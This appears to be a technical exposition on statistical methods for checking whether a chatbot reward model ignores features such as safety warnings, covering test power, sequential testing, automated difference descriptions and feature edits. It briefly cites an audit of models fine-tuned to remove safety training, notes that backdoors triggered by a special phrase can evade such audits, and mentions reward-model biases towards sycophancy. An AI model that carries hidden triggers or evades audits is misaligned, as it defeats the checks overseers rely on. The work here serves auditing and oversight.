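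Some earlier experiments suggested that kernel tests lose little power in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues found that one of these, by Gretton and colleagues, shifted the mean in every dimension, so each added dimension brought more signal. They propose keeping the KL divergence between the distributions constant as dimensions are added, so that the amount of signal stays the same. They also point out that the error in estimating squared MMD does not grow with dimension. This does not imply good power, because squared MMD itself approaches zero.

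A classifier that assumes only a few features matter can recover much of the lost power. Chen and Lei tried this on a problem where only five of 200 features affected the outcome. With 1,000 items, the lasso, a logistic regression that pushes most of its weights to zero, had clearly more power than ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. Describing chatbot answers with a short table of named features makes a similar assumption.

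### Faults that affect only some answers

An ignored feature often matters for only some prompts. Suppose that warnings appear in 80% of approved answers and 50% of model answers to medical questions, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If a fifth of the prompts are medical, the overall gap is 6 percentage points instead of 30. The best possible classifier is then 53% accurate, and 80% power requires about 1,700 test items instead of 67. A tester who suspects that the groups differ on medical answers should test those answers separately, because 67 test items would then be enough.

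The earlier result that the MMD test did no better than chance at 20% substitution directly measures this effect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models, varying the proportions in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran the test 100 times on each mixture. At 20% substitution, the test's power was about 0.05.

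In the same paper, text classifiers trained to separate four models from their 8-bit versions reached accuracies of 48.7% to 51.65%. The paper takes this as strong evidence that text classifiers are ineffective for this purpose. Each comparison used 1,000 validation answers from each version, which by the formula gives 80% power to detect a true accuracy of about 52.8%, but only 23% power to detect one of 51%. The classifiers evidently found no large difference, but they could easily have missed a small one.

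### Measuring power by planting a known omission

The formula requires the classifier's true accuracy, which the tester doesn't know, and no equally simple formula exists for a kernel test on real text. Simulation avoids both problems. As Reddi and colleagues describe, the tester creates two groups that are known to differ, runs the test many times on fresh samples of the planned size, and counts how often it rejects the null hypothesis.

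For the chatbot, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the approved answers at random into two groups, keeping the answers to each prompt together.
2. In one group, remove the warning from three in eight of the answers that have one. This lowers the share with a warning from 80% to 50%.
3. Run the whole procedure, including the training of any classifier or kernel.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, and record the share of runs in which the test rejects.
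5. Do the same with smaller omissions, and with no omission at all to check the false-alarm rate.

With 100 test items and a nearly ideal classifier, the tester might then report that the test found no difference. The report would add that the test had about a 92% chance of detecting a fall in warnings from 80% to 50%, but only about a 26% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. This is much more useful than "p = 0.31" to someone deciding whether to use the reward model.

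The edits must not introduce other differences that a classifier could detect. Deleting the warnings, for example, shortens the answers, and a classifier may detect their length. Replacing each warning with a harmless sentence of similar length reduces this problem. Both simulated groups come from one set of approved answers, so they are smaller than the groups in the real test, and the measured power is probably too low. The detection rate for missing warnings is a poor guide to the test's power to detect wrong doses, which may need a separate simulation.

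Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, did a similar calibration with altered models. They trained three chatbots further to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. A separate program scored how toxic each answer was, and the test compared each altered version's scores with the original's. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer samples for versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues caution that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a special phrase triggers.

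### Intervals for a result that is not significant

Suppose a classifier labels 104 of 200 test items correctly. The p-value is 0.31, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 45% to 59%. If warnings were the only difference between the two samples and the classifier had learned to use them, an accuracy of 59% would mean a gap of 18 percentage points in how often warnings appear. The data therefore do not rule out a substantial fault.

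The upper end of the interval applies only to the classifier that the tester trained. A better classifier might separate the groups more successfully, so the upper end doesn't limit how different the groups can be.

A named feature doesn't have this problem. If 78 of 100 approved answers and 74 of 100 model answers carry a warning, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −8 to 16 percentage points. If the tester had decided in advance that only gaps of at least 20 points matter, this result would be good evidence that the model passes on warnings. With a threshold of 10 points, it would be inconclusive. A count of zero can also mislead when defects are rare. If none of 300 model answers contains a dangerous instruction, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of answers.

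### When a large sample rejects everything

A very large sample has the opposite problem, because even harmless differences become statistically significant. An accuracy of 51% becomes significant at about 6,800 test items. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy (2014)*, a critique of neuroscience methods, argues that what matters is whether accuracy is well above chance.

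One remedy is to report a lower bound on the difference. Michel and Näf use the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of one distribution that would have to change to match the other. In the chatbot example it is 0.30, the gap in warnings. The tester adds the classifier's accuracies on the two groups, subtracts 1, and subtracts 1.645 standard errors. With 100 test answers in each group, and accuracies of 80% on approved answers and 50% on model answers, the bound is 0.30 − 0.105, or about 0.19. The tester can be 95% confident that at least 19% of the model's answers would have to change to match the approved ones. For rare differences, Michel and Näf offer a version that uses every cutoff. It gives a positive bound in their 12-dimensional example, where the ordinary version gives zero.

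The other remedy is to test against a stated tolerance, as the AUC test of Chen and Lei does. They used it to check the predicted probabilities of three models that label handwritten digits:

| Model | Accuracy at labelling digits | Lower bound on AUC − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| XGBoost | 0.95 | 0.014 |

With 60,000 images, a test of exact equality would reject all three models. The bounds show that XGBoost's probabilities are much closer to the truth than the random forest's, although the two models are equally accurate.

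The hard part is choosing the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set theirs by measuring differences they considered acceptable. One was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038 on their scale. With this tolerance and 4,000 samples, the test still flagged all five versions that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. Another was the change in translation quality from adding worked examples to the prompt. A model specialised in many languages exceeded this tolerance in nearly every run after only 100 samples. For a reward model, a natural tolerance is the difference between approved answers written by two groups of people.

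Serious defects need their own limits, much stricter than the tolerance for the overall difference. The dangerous instruction that appears in 1% of approved answers and 3% of model answers changes the total variation distance by only 0.02, which is less than many harmless differences in style do.

### Testing repeatedly during training

Developers may want to run the check many times, as new answers arrive or as training produces new versions of the model. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the example of researchers who find no effect in a drug trial with 100 participants and try again with 200. The second p-value is invalid because the first test already gave them one chance of a false positive. If a tester adds data in ten equal batches and runs a two-sided test at a significance level of 0.05 after each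 one, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited batches, it approaches 100%.

Anytime-valid tests allow the tester to check the results after every item and stop at any point. Many of them work like a betting game. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each new pair of answers, bets a fraction λ of the current wealth on a payoff v that averages zero if the two distributions are the same. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λv. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20. If the distributions are the same, no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the tester checks.

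In the chatbot example, let v be 1 if only the approved answer has a warning, −1 if only the model answer has one, and 0 otherwise. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Wealth grows fastest with λ = 0.6, when its logarithm increases by an average of 0.4 · ln 1.6 + 0.1 · ln 0.4 = 0.096 per pair. The logarithm must reach ln 20, or 3.0, for wealth to reach 20, so the test stops after a little over 31 pairs on average. A comparison of the two rates with a fixed sample size needs about 30 answers in each group for 80% power, so being able to stop at any time requires few extra samples here.

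This calculation assumes that the tester knows which feature to bet on and how much to bet. In practice, both must be learned during the test. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) uses a classifier to bet on which group each new item comes from, then adds the item to the classifier's training data, so every item serves for both testing and training. The kernel test of Xu and colleagues bets on the witness function. Earlier methods chose the size of the bet from all past payoffs, including those from the first few rounds, when the witness function was still poor. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how well the current function would do by leaving out each past item in turn and betting on it. This raised power by more than 5% on some problems compared with two standard betting methods.

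Most testers also have a limited number of approved answers. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how to change the bets when the number of items has a fixed limit. When few items remain and wealth is low, there is no reason to keep betting cautiously.

Testing many versions of a model is a different problem because each version has its own null hypothesis. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of versions. For 20 versions, a betting test must then reach a wealth of 400 instead of 20. An accuracy test with a 65% accurate classifier needs about 145 test items per version for 80% power, instead of 67. If the developers change the model in response to each result, they need new approved answers for later tests, since the old ones have in effect become training data.

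## Describing the difference in terms people can read

When a test rejects the null hypothesis, the tester knows that approved answers and model answers differ but not how. To repair the reward model or dismiss the difference as harmless, someone has to describe the difference in words, such as "the model's answers contain fewer warnings". Methods range from simply reading a few well-chosen answers to having language models write and check the descriptions.

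### Reading the most telling items

The tester can sort the answers by the classifier's logit and read those at each end of the list. In the chatbot example, every answer at the "approved" end has a warning and none at the "model" end does. Topic, tone and clarity vary at both ends, so the warning stands out.

Sorting helps most when the difference is rare. If 3% of model answers contain a dangerous instruction, a random sample of 20 has a 54% chance of including none. A classifier that has learned to recognise the instruction puts those answers at the end of the list. The classifier must not have trained on the answers it sorts, because it may give extreme scores to answers it has memorised.

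*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading for images. One model captions images from each end of the list, usually fewer than ten, and another summarises the captions. The researchers argue that the order of the scores can reveal rare differences even when the classifier's boundary between the groups is poor.

Kernel tests can rank items too. In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give each item an influence score, which is how much the test statistic falls when they remove that item. They compared 200 pictures of squares with a group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. In the mixed group, the median score was positive for the ellipses and negative for the squares, as it should be. When they compared healthy and diseased retinas, scores tended to rise with disease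 severity. Removing the highest-scoring items also raised the p-value, but this is weak evidence because the score is defined by how much each removal lowers the statistic.

### Weights on named features

A logistic regression on a table of named features gives each feature a weight. In the chatbot example, the ideal weights are ln 4 for warnings and zero for clarity, as calculated earlier. A feature's weight is based on comparing answers that are alike in every other feature in the table, whereas a gap in frequency is calculated from one feature alone. The two can disagree, as they did when clarity was equally common in both groups but had a weight of −0.75, so the tester should report both. Features measured in different units, such as length in words, need rescaling before their weights can be compared.

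### The places where the distributions differ most

The mean-embedding test, which did well on the conference articles, also returns something readable. As Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) describe in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, it takes two equally large samples of items in the form of lists of numbers, and compares them at a few test locations, which are points in the same space as the items. For a location v and the i-th item from each group, let

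zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v).

With one location and n items per group, the statistic is n times the squared mean of z, divided by the variance of z. With J locations, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. If the distributions are the same, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom. The procedure moves the locations to maximize the statistic on half of the data, then calculates the p-value on the other half. The final locations show where the groups differ.

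Suppose the tester uses the kernel that equals 1 when two answers agree on both clarity and warnings. There are then four possible locations:

| Location | Mean of z | Variance of z | Squared mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a warning | +0.24 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Clear, no warning | −0.24 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Unclear, with a warning | +0.06 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Unclear, no warning | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

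The best location is a clear answer without a warning. With 100 test answers in each group, the statistic there is about 15, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The witness function of MMD has the same size for both kinds of clear answer, but the mean-embedding test also accounts for how noisy each difference is.

On the articles, Jitkrittum and colleagues used one location and 2,000 word stems. To see what separated Bayesian inference from neuroscience, they counted how often each stem was among the location's five largest values over 500 trials. The top seven were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb". Most are recognisable technical terms, though "iii" is not. For positive and negative facial expressions, the average location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines. These results are plausible, but there were no correct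 answers to score them against. Optimising the location had a much clearer benefit, since the test's power to distinguish Bayesian from deep-learning articles was 0.954 with an optimised location and 0.034 with a random one.

A related test, based on characteristic functions, compares the groups' averages of sine and cosine waves at chosen frequencies. It did better than the mean-embedding test when the groups differed only in the fine structure of a grid of clusters, but worse on the articles (0.688 for the same pair). Frequencies are also harder to interpret than locations. A location can still be hard to interpret if the representation is a text embedding, so the tester may have to look up the answers nearest to it.

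### Selecting variables through kernel weights

Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, look for the features that differ instead of the places. They use a Gaussian kernel with a separate weight a_d for each of D features:

k(x, y) = exp(−(1/D) · Σ a_d² (x_d − y_d)²/γ_d²),

where γ_d sets the scale of feature d. Training chooses the weights by much the same criterion as for a deep kernel, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The result is a short list of features.

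They also define which features discriminate between the groups and so belong on the list. These are all the features outside the largest set that has the same distribution in both groups and is independent of all the other features within each group. The definition covers features that differ only in how they combine. For example, the two base distributions used earlier differ only in how often clarity and warnings occur together, so both features belong on the list.

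The strength of the penalty is difficult to choose. If it is too strong, the list omits real differences, and if it is too weak, the list includes many irrelevant features. One procedure picks a strength that gives high estimated power and a low permutation p-value for the selected features. Another combines the results from many strengths. In experiments on artificial data, where the right features were known, both improved on earlier methods, and the combined procedure did best when samples were small.

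### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an individual item contribute to the difference between the groups. Javanbakhat and colleagues use a network to embed images, and their test statistic is the squared distance between the groups' average embeddings. They compute the gradient of this statistic with respect to each activation in a late layer, then average the gradients within each channel. They weight the channels by these averages to produce a heat map for each image.

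When one group contained squares and the other ellipses, the maps highlighted corners and curves. In brain scans grouped by hippocampal volume, they highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it. These are useful sanity checks, but the researchers knew in advance where the difference was and judged the maps by eye.

The same idea could highlight words in a chatbot's answers. It would work better on the approved answers than on the model's, because a warning that the model omits can't be highlighted in its answer.

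### Descriptions in ordinary language

With all of these methods, either the tester supplies the features or someone has to work out what the selected items or regions have in common. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used language models to find and describe such differences. A proposer based on GPT-3 takes five texts from each group and generates a candidate description of how they differ. A verifier then takes 400 random pairs, with one text from each group, and picks the text in each pair that fits the description better.

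Five random texts can fail to show a real difference. In the chatbot example, the approved answers would contain no more warnings than the model's in about a quarter of such draws. Zhong and colleagues therefore also drew texts that a classifier could assign to their group with high confidence. They generated 60 descriptions for each problem and ranked them by how often each one identified the right text in a pair. "Contains a warning" would score 65%, the same as its AUC.

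They tested the system on 54 datasets for which people had already described one class of texts. Counting the best of five attempts, GPT-3 with no extra training and no verifier produced a description close to a human one in 7% of cases. Training the proposer and adding the verifier raised this to 61%, and a larger proposer raised it to 76%. In seven of the 13 remaining failures, the description correlated with the right answer but meant something else. Sometimes the system was more accurate than people. Several papers had used one dataset to test whether models could recognise subjective text, but the system described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, which is where the texts came from.

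Groups of answers can differ in many ways, most of them uninteresting. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues therefore tell the proposer what the user wants to know. They tested the system on artificial problems, each with a relevant difference and an irrelevant one that was more obvious. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system found the relevant difference in 27% of cases. This fell to 15% without the goal and 8% without the verifier. Newer models would probably do better, but stating the goal is still sensible. For a reward model, the goal might be to find properties that affect whether users are satisfied with an answer.

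Another approach is to compare items two at a time. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model explain how the items in each pair differ, group the explanations into features, and fit a statistical model that scores every item on every feature. The statistical model allows for the language model's tendency to favour whichever item comes first, and helps to remove features with unreliable scores. On 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 planted features and cost $3.45. Giving all the letters to a strong language model at once recovered 13 and cost $0.26. The planted features were almost uncorrelated, which makes them easier to separate than the features of most real texts.

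Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, designed a procedure for comparing an original language model with an altered one. It would suit matched approved and model answers with little change:

1. Group the prompts by subject, and collect a response from each model to every prompt.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from one subject and ask it to describe the difference.
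3. Give the description to another language model, which reads responses to new prompts without knowing their source and scores from 0 to 100 how well each fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Test whether the scores differ between the two sources, with a correction for the number of descriptions.

In the first experiment, a model was instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, so the true difference was known. The procedure produced a description that passed the strict test for almost every subject, but the description matched the persona for only 65% of subjects. The other descriptions mostly named related but less specific traits. They also separated the models less well on new responses, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matching descriptions.

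The procedure can also find no differences. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about values and personality, but an average of 10 out of 50 passed on prompts that asked the models to complete factual statements. The altered model gave incomplete or wrong answers to these more often. Pope and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had used only the prompts about values and personality. Each description cost about $0.09 to generate and test.

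### Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features without anyone proposing them. It is a network trained to reconstruct another model's internal activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero for any one input. Under this constraint, many of the numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of dogs.

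*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A language model labels each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not. The Llama model processes every document in both groups, whichever model wrote it, and the method ranks the features by the difference between the groups in how often they are active.

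They checked the method on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. A language model compared the five top-ranked features with the known difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The average score was 0.75 for the film descriptions and 0.8 for the answers. When they compared chatbots, they found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. The method found larger differences than language models that read the answers directly, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a similar pair of methods and reaches a less favourable conclusion about autoencoders, so both methods are worth trying if the budget allows.

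Autoencoders also work for images. Flora and colleagues built pairs of image collections that differed in only about 5% of their images, such as dogs with surfboards in one and dogs with motorcycles in the other. Descriptions from their autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.55 to the right answer, compared with 0.30 for a method that captions a random selection of images. This similarity is a rough measure based on text embeddings.

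An autoencoder can find only differences that its features represent. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that the company that released the autoencoder had removed many harmful ones. A tester looking for dangerous instructions could therefore lack the features they need. Features can also have gaps. For instance, a general feature for warnings may stay inactive on medical warnings because a more specific feature covers them. Flora and colleagues therefore combine the autoencoder with the classifier ranking described earlier, which does not depend on a fixed list of features.

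### Testing 200 candidate features

Suppose the tester compares 200 named features between the two groups, each at a significance level of 0.05. If none of them differs, the expected number of false findings is 200 × 0.05 = 10, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 30,000 if the features are independent. False findings can also look large. With 100 answers in each group and features that appear in half of them, the largest of the 200 gaps would typically be about 21 percentage points, even though the gap for that feature would average zero on new answers.

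Dividing the significance level of 0.05 by 200, to 0.00025, keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but the tester may miss many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than k × 0.05/200, where k is its rank. The feature with that p-value and all features ranked before it count as findings.

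For example, suppose 17 of the 200 features have p-values below 0.05. About ten of these would be expected by chance, and the seven smallest are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.00020 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| 6 | 0.00140 | 0.00150 |
| 7 | 0.00400 | 0.00175 |

If all the later p-values also exceed their limits, the procedure keeps the first six. It keeps the fifth, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the sixth is within its limit. Dividing by 200 would keep only the first three. The more lenient procedure suits a search for candidates that the tester will check further.

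The guarantee holds if the features are independent or positively related in a certain way. Another method, which works however the features are related, is to shuffle the group labels many times and record the largest standardised gap among the 200 features each time. A gap under the original labels is significant after correction if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. When many features overlap, this is less strict than dividing the significance threshold by 200.

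### Confirming a description on new items

If the list of features is fixed in advance, the tester can use all the data and only has to correct for the number of features tested. But a person or model who writes a description after reading the answers may have considered and dropped any number of patterns before settling on one that happened to fit, so the number to correct for is unknown. The description therefore needs to be tested on answers that weren't used to write it, and the correction then has to cover only the descriptions tested on those answers.

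When the list of features is fixed, splitting the data may even waste it. Suppose a feature appears in 80% of approved answers and 65% of model answers. Testing it at a level of 0.00025 takes about 350 answers in each group for 80% power. If the tester first uses separate data to narrow the list from 200 features to ten, the final test takes only about 230 per group, but the narrowing requires additional answers.

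The tester can use the classifier's training data to propose written descriptions and the test data to confirm them. The scores for ranking answers come from cross-fitting within the training data. The data should again be split by prompt, and the tester should fix the wording of each description and the instructions for judging it before looking at the test data.

A person or language model also has to judge whether each answer fits the description, and mistakes distort the result. If a judge recognises 80% of warnings and reports a warning in 10% of the answers without one, a true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 21. The judge should not know which group an answer came from, since knowing could create a gap where none exists. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the gaps measured by a language model and by people. The language model measured a larger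 gap than people did for all five findings that the paper describes in detail. For example, it measured a gap of 38 percentage points for airline reviews that mention a lack of legroom, while people measured 16. It is therefore a good idea to have people judge at least a sample of the answers.

The system in that paper produced 3,296 findings, and the researchers chose 21 for people to check, partly because they seemed likely to pass. Thirteen passed, at a false discovery rate of 10%. Because of how the 21 were chosen, their success rate is little help in estimating how many of the other 3,275 would pass.

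Even a confirmed description may cover only part of the difference. If warnings alone give an AUC of 0.65 but the classifier reaches 0.75, the groups must differ in some other way. The tester can select answers so that warnings are equally common in both groups, then rerun the test to look for remaining differences.

### When several descriptions fit

Features that tend to occur together produce several descriptions that all pass. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of answers with a warning are long, compared with 30% of answers without one. Warnings are still the only thing that the reward model has missed, but long answers are now more common among the approved answers as well:

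| | Approved answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long, overall | 78% | 60% |
| Long, among answers with a warning | 90% | 90% |
| Long, among answers without a warning | 30% | 30% |
| With a warning, among long answers | 92% | 75% |
| With a warning, among short answers | 36% | 13% |

The description "the model's answers are shorter" would pass a test on new answers, given enough of them. But the difference in length disappears among answers with a warning and among answers without one, while the difference in warnings remains among both long and short answers. The difference in warnings therefore accounts for the difference in length, not the other way around.

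This comparison depends on measuring both features well. If the judge misses a fifth of the warnings, then among the answers it labels as having none, 57% of the approved ones are long, compared with 40% of the model's, so length now seems to matter independently of warnings. Automatic selection does not solve the problem. Both features discriminate between the groups by the definition of Mitsuzawa and colleagues, but a strong penalty may keep only one of them, which may not be warnings. A feature's absence from the selected list is therefore poor evidence that it makes no difference.

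Language models tend to combine correlated features in a single description. Pope and colleagues point out that their procedure encourages this, because a description with several cues separates the groups better than a description with one. One of their descriptions of a model combined step-by-step reasoning, explicit ethical limits and an emphasis on transparency. Such a description can pass the test even if some of its parts are wrong. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system avoided some of these combinations by cutting off each description at the first comma or full stop. A tester can also split a long description into parts and test each one, counting every part when correcting for multiple comparisons.

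Different descriptions may also be paraphrases of one another. Pope and colleagues group descriptions that give similar scores to the same responses and keep a few from each group. But two descriptions can give similar scores without meaning the same thing. If "contains a warning" and "says when to see a doctor" agree on 97% of answers, a test set of 200 contains only about six answers on which they differ. To find out which one people care about and which the reward model ignores, the tester has to edit answers so that only one of the two changes.

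## Checking whether a reward model really ignores the feature

A description can pass every test on new answers and still be of a feature that nobody cares about. Before anyone repairs the reward model, the tester has to find out whether the feature matters to people and whether the model's score responds to it.

### Two false alarms

Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into a harmless difference when they used two-sample tests to judge early image generators. They trained generators of several sizes on photographs of bedrooms and faces, for between 1 and 200 passes through the data, and compared the generated images with 10,000 held-out photographs. On raw pixels, every test separated real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however good or bad the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in everything they produced.

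Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed all the images through a network pretrained on natural photographs and ran the tests on its output. The results now differed between generators, and they thought the rankings were good enough to help choose a model, though they admitted that checking this objectively was difficult. This worked because the pretrained network responded to edges and shapes rather than to the checkerboard. Like any representation, the network's output could also have hidden real faults.

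In chatbot answers, the equivalent of the checkerboard might be one language model's habit of using headings or dashes. A tester can reduce such differences by having a single model paraphrase every answer in both groups. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a set of test cases for reward models, used paraphrasing for a similar purpose. It had a language model rewrite every answer with different words and syntax but the same meaning, and checked whether the reward models' preferences stayed the same. It also tested whether style alone could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Paraphrasing has a drawback for someone looking for ignored features, since it may soften or drop a warning.

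The second false alarm comes from the positive examples. In *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, the example burritos contain more carbon-14 than later ones, so a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, and "the approved burritos are more radioactive" would be a correct description. Nobody wants the radioactivity, but nothing in the examples distinguishes it from properties people do want, such as being edible.

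In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post, Jessica Taylor questioned why burritos full of nanomachines pass as natural in the story, since natural burritos contain no nanomachines. Armstrong replied that such burritos are unnatural but not ruled out, because some of the examples contain metal, whereas ordinary burritos lack a property that all the examples share. He admitted that a different story might have been better. The experts who add warnings out of habit are a more realistic case. In both cases, more examples from the same source would only make the accidental feature look more essential, so the tester has to vary the feature and ask people whether it matters.

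### Three checks

For each feature that the tester has found and described, there are three things to check:

1. Is the feature more common in one sample than in the other?
2. Does the reward stay the same when the tester edits only that feature?
3. Do people's judgements change under the same edit?

| Frequency differs between the samples? | Reward changes with the edit? | People's judgement changes with the edit? | Conclusion |
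|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Ignored feature |
| Yes | Yes | No, or by less than the reward | Over-relied feature |
| Yes | No | No | Artefact of the base distributions, or a companion of another feature |
| No | No | No | Irrelevant feature |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, by as much as the reward | Correctly learned feature; the samples differ for another reason |
| No | No | Yes | Ignored feature that the sample comparison missed |

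The edits can separate these cases because, unlike the log ratio of the two samples, they don't involve the base distributions. Adding a warning to an answer changes both the score people give it and the score the model gives it. The difference between these two changes is the model's error on warnings, wherever the original answer came from.

The third row covers the two false alarms and the earlier example in which length differed only because answers with warnings tend to be long. Changing the length alone would affect neither the reward nor people's judgement.

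The result in the last row can occur when the experts' drafts rarely contain warnings, so that two errors cancel, or when the test has low power. Features that people are known to care about are therefore worth testing with an edit even if the samples show no difference.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found the familiar problems with length, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, and also biases towards the styles of particular language models. A style that identifies which model wrote an answer may therefore also raise its score, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every stylistic difference as an artefact without editing it and checking whether the score changes.

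### Putting both changes on one scale

The second row of the table compares a change in reward with a change in people's judgement, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts both on the same scale. If a share s of people prefer the edited version, people's score for it is higher by ln[s/(1 − s)]. In the chatbot example, people value a warning at ln 4, so they prefer the version with a warning 80% of the time. A reward model that ignores warnings scores both versions the same, so it predicts that people choose each one 50% of the time. The model from the earlier example that gave clarity 2.14 points instead of 1.39 would predict that people choose the clearer version 89% of the time, when they actually choose it 80%.

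Detecting a strong preference takes few comparisons. With 18 edited pairs, each from a different prompt and judged by a different person, the tester can conclude that people favour warnings if at least 13 choose the version with one. If the true rate of choosing the warning is 80%, the tester will reach this conclusion 87% of the time.

To show that the reward does not change, the tester needs a confidence interval rather than a p-value. Suppose 400 edits change the score by 0.03 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.13, so a warning raises the score by less than a tenth of the 1.39 points it should. Scoring answers costs very little, so it makes sense to edit every candidate feature and measure the reward first, then pay people to judge the features that look suspicious.

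The average change can be zero even when the model responds to the feature. For example, a warning might add a point to medical answers and take a point from an equal number of cooking answers. The tester should therefore look at the changes for each subject separately. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) note in their paper on RATE, a method for measuring what reward models respond to.

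### Why edits are seldom clean

Comparing the average reward of answers with and without a warning, instead of editing the answers, can make a reward model appear to value warnings when it ignores them. In the earlier base distribution, 80% of clear answers carry a warning, compared with 20% of unclear ones, and the reward model gives 2.14 points for clarity and nothing for warnings. Of the answers with a warning, 80% are clear, so their average reward is 1.71. For the others it is 0.43. The gap of 1.28 is close to the 1.39 that people think a warning is worth, so the model would appear to value warnings almost correctly.

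Editing avoids this mistake only if it changes nothing else. Language models now do most of the editing, and they tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. To show the effect, Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews that began with a vowel so that they began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One misspelt review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which made it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points.

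Reber and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o change the feature and then change it back. They then compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. For the misspelt review, both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter was zero, as it should be. Across all the reviews, the estimate from single rewrites grew more misleading as they added more spelling mistakes, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

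The method assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the reward simply adds to that of the other features. The first assumption is doubtful for a feature like warnings. Suppose a reward model gives 0.02 points for each extra word and nothing for warnings. A 30-word warning then raises the score by 0.6 points, and rewriting twice doesn't help, because one version is always 30 words longer than the other. The tester would conclude that the model gives warnings some weight. Swapping in a harmless sentence of the same length, as in the simulated omissions, solves this problem unless people find the new sentence so irrelevant that they think less of the answer.

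Sometimes a feature cannot be changed in isolation, even by hand. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the feature was answering the question before adding context, and the prompt asked why cattle can fly. The original answer was muddled, saying both that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly" and that they can't naturally fly. Adding a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly raised the reward from 0.3 to 3.0, but it made the answer more clearly correct as well as more direct. A better answer to the same prompt already began with this statement, and moving it to the end lowered the reward from 7.1 to 5.8. The effect of directness is probably closer to this smaller change.

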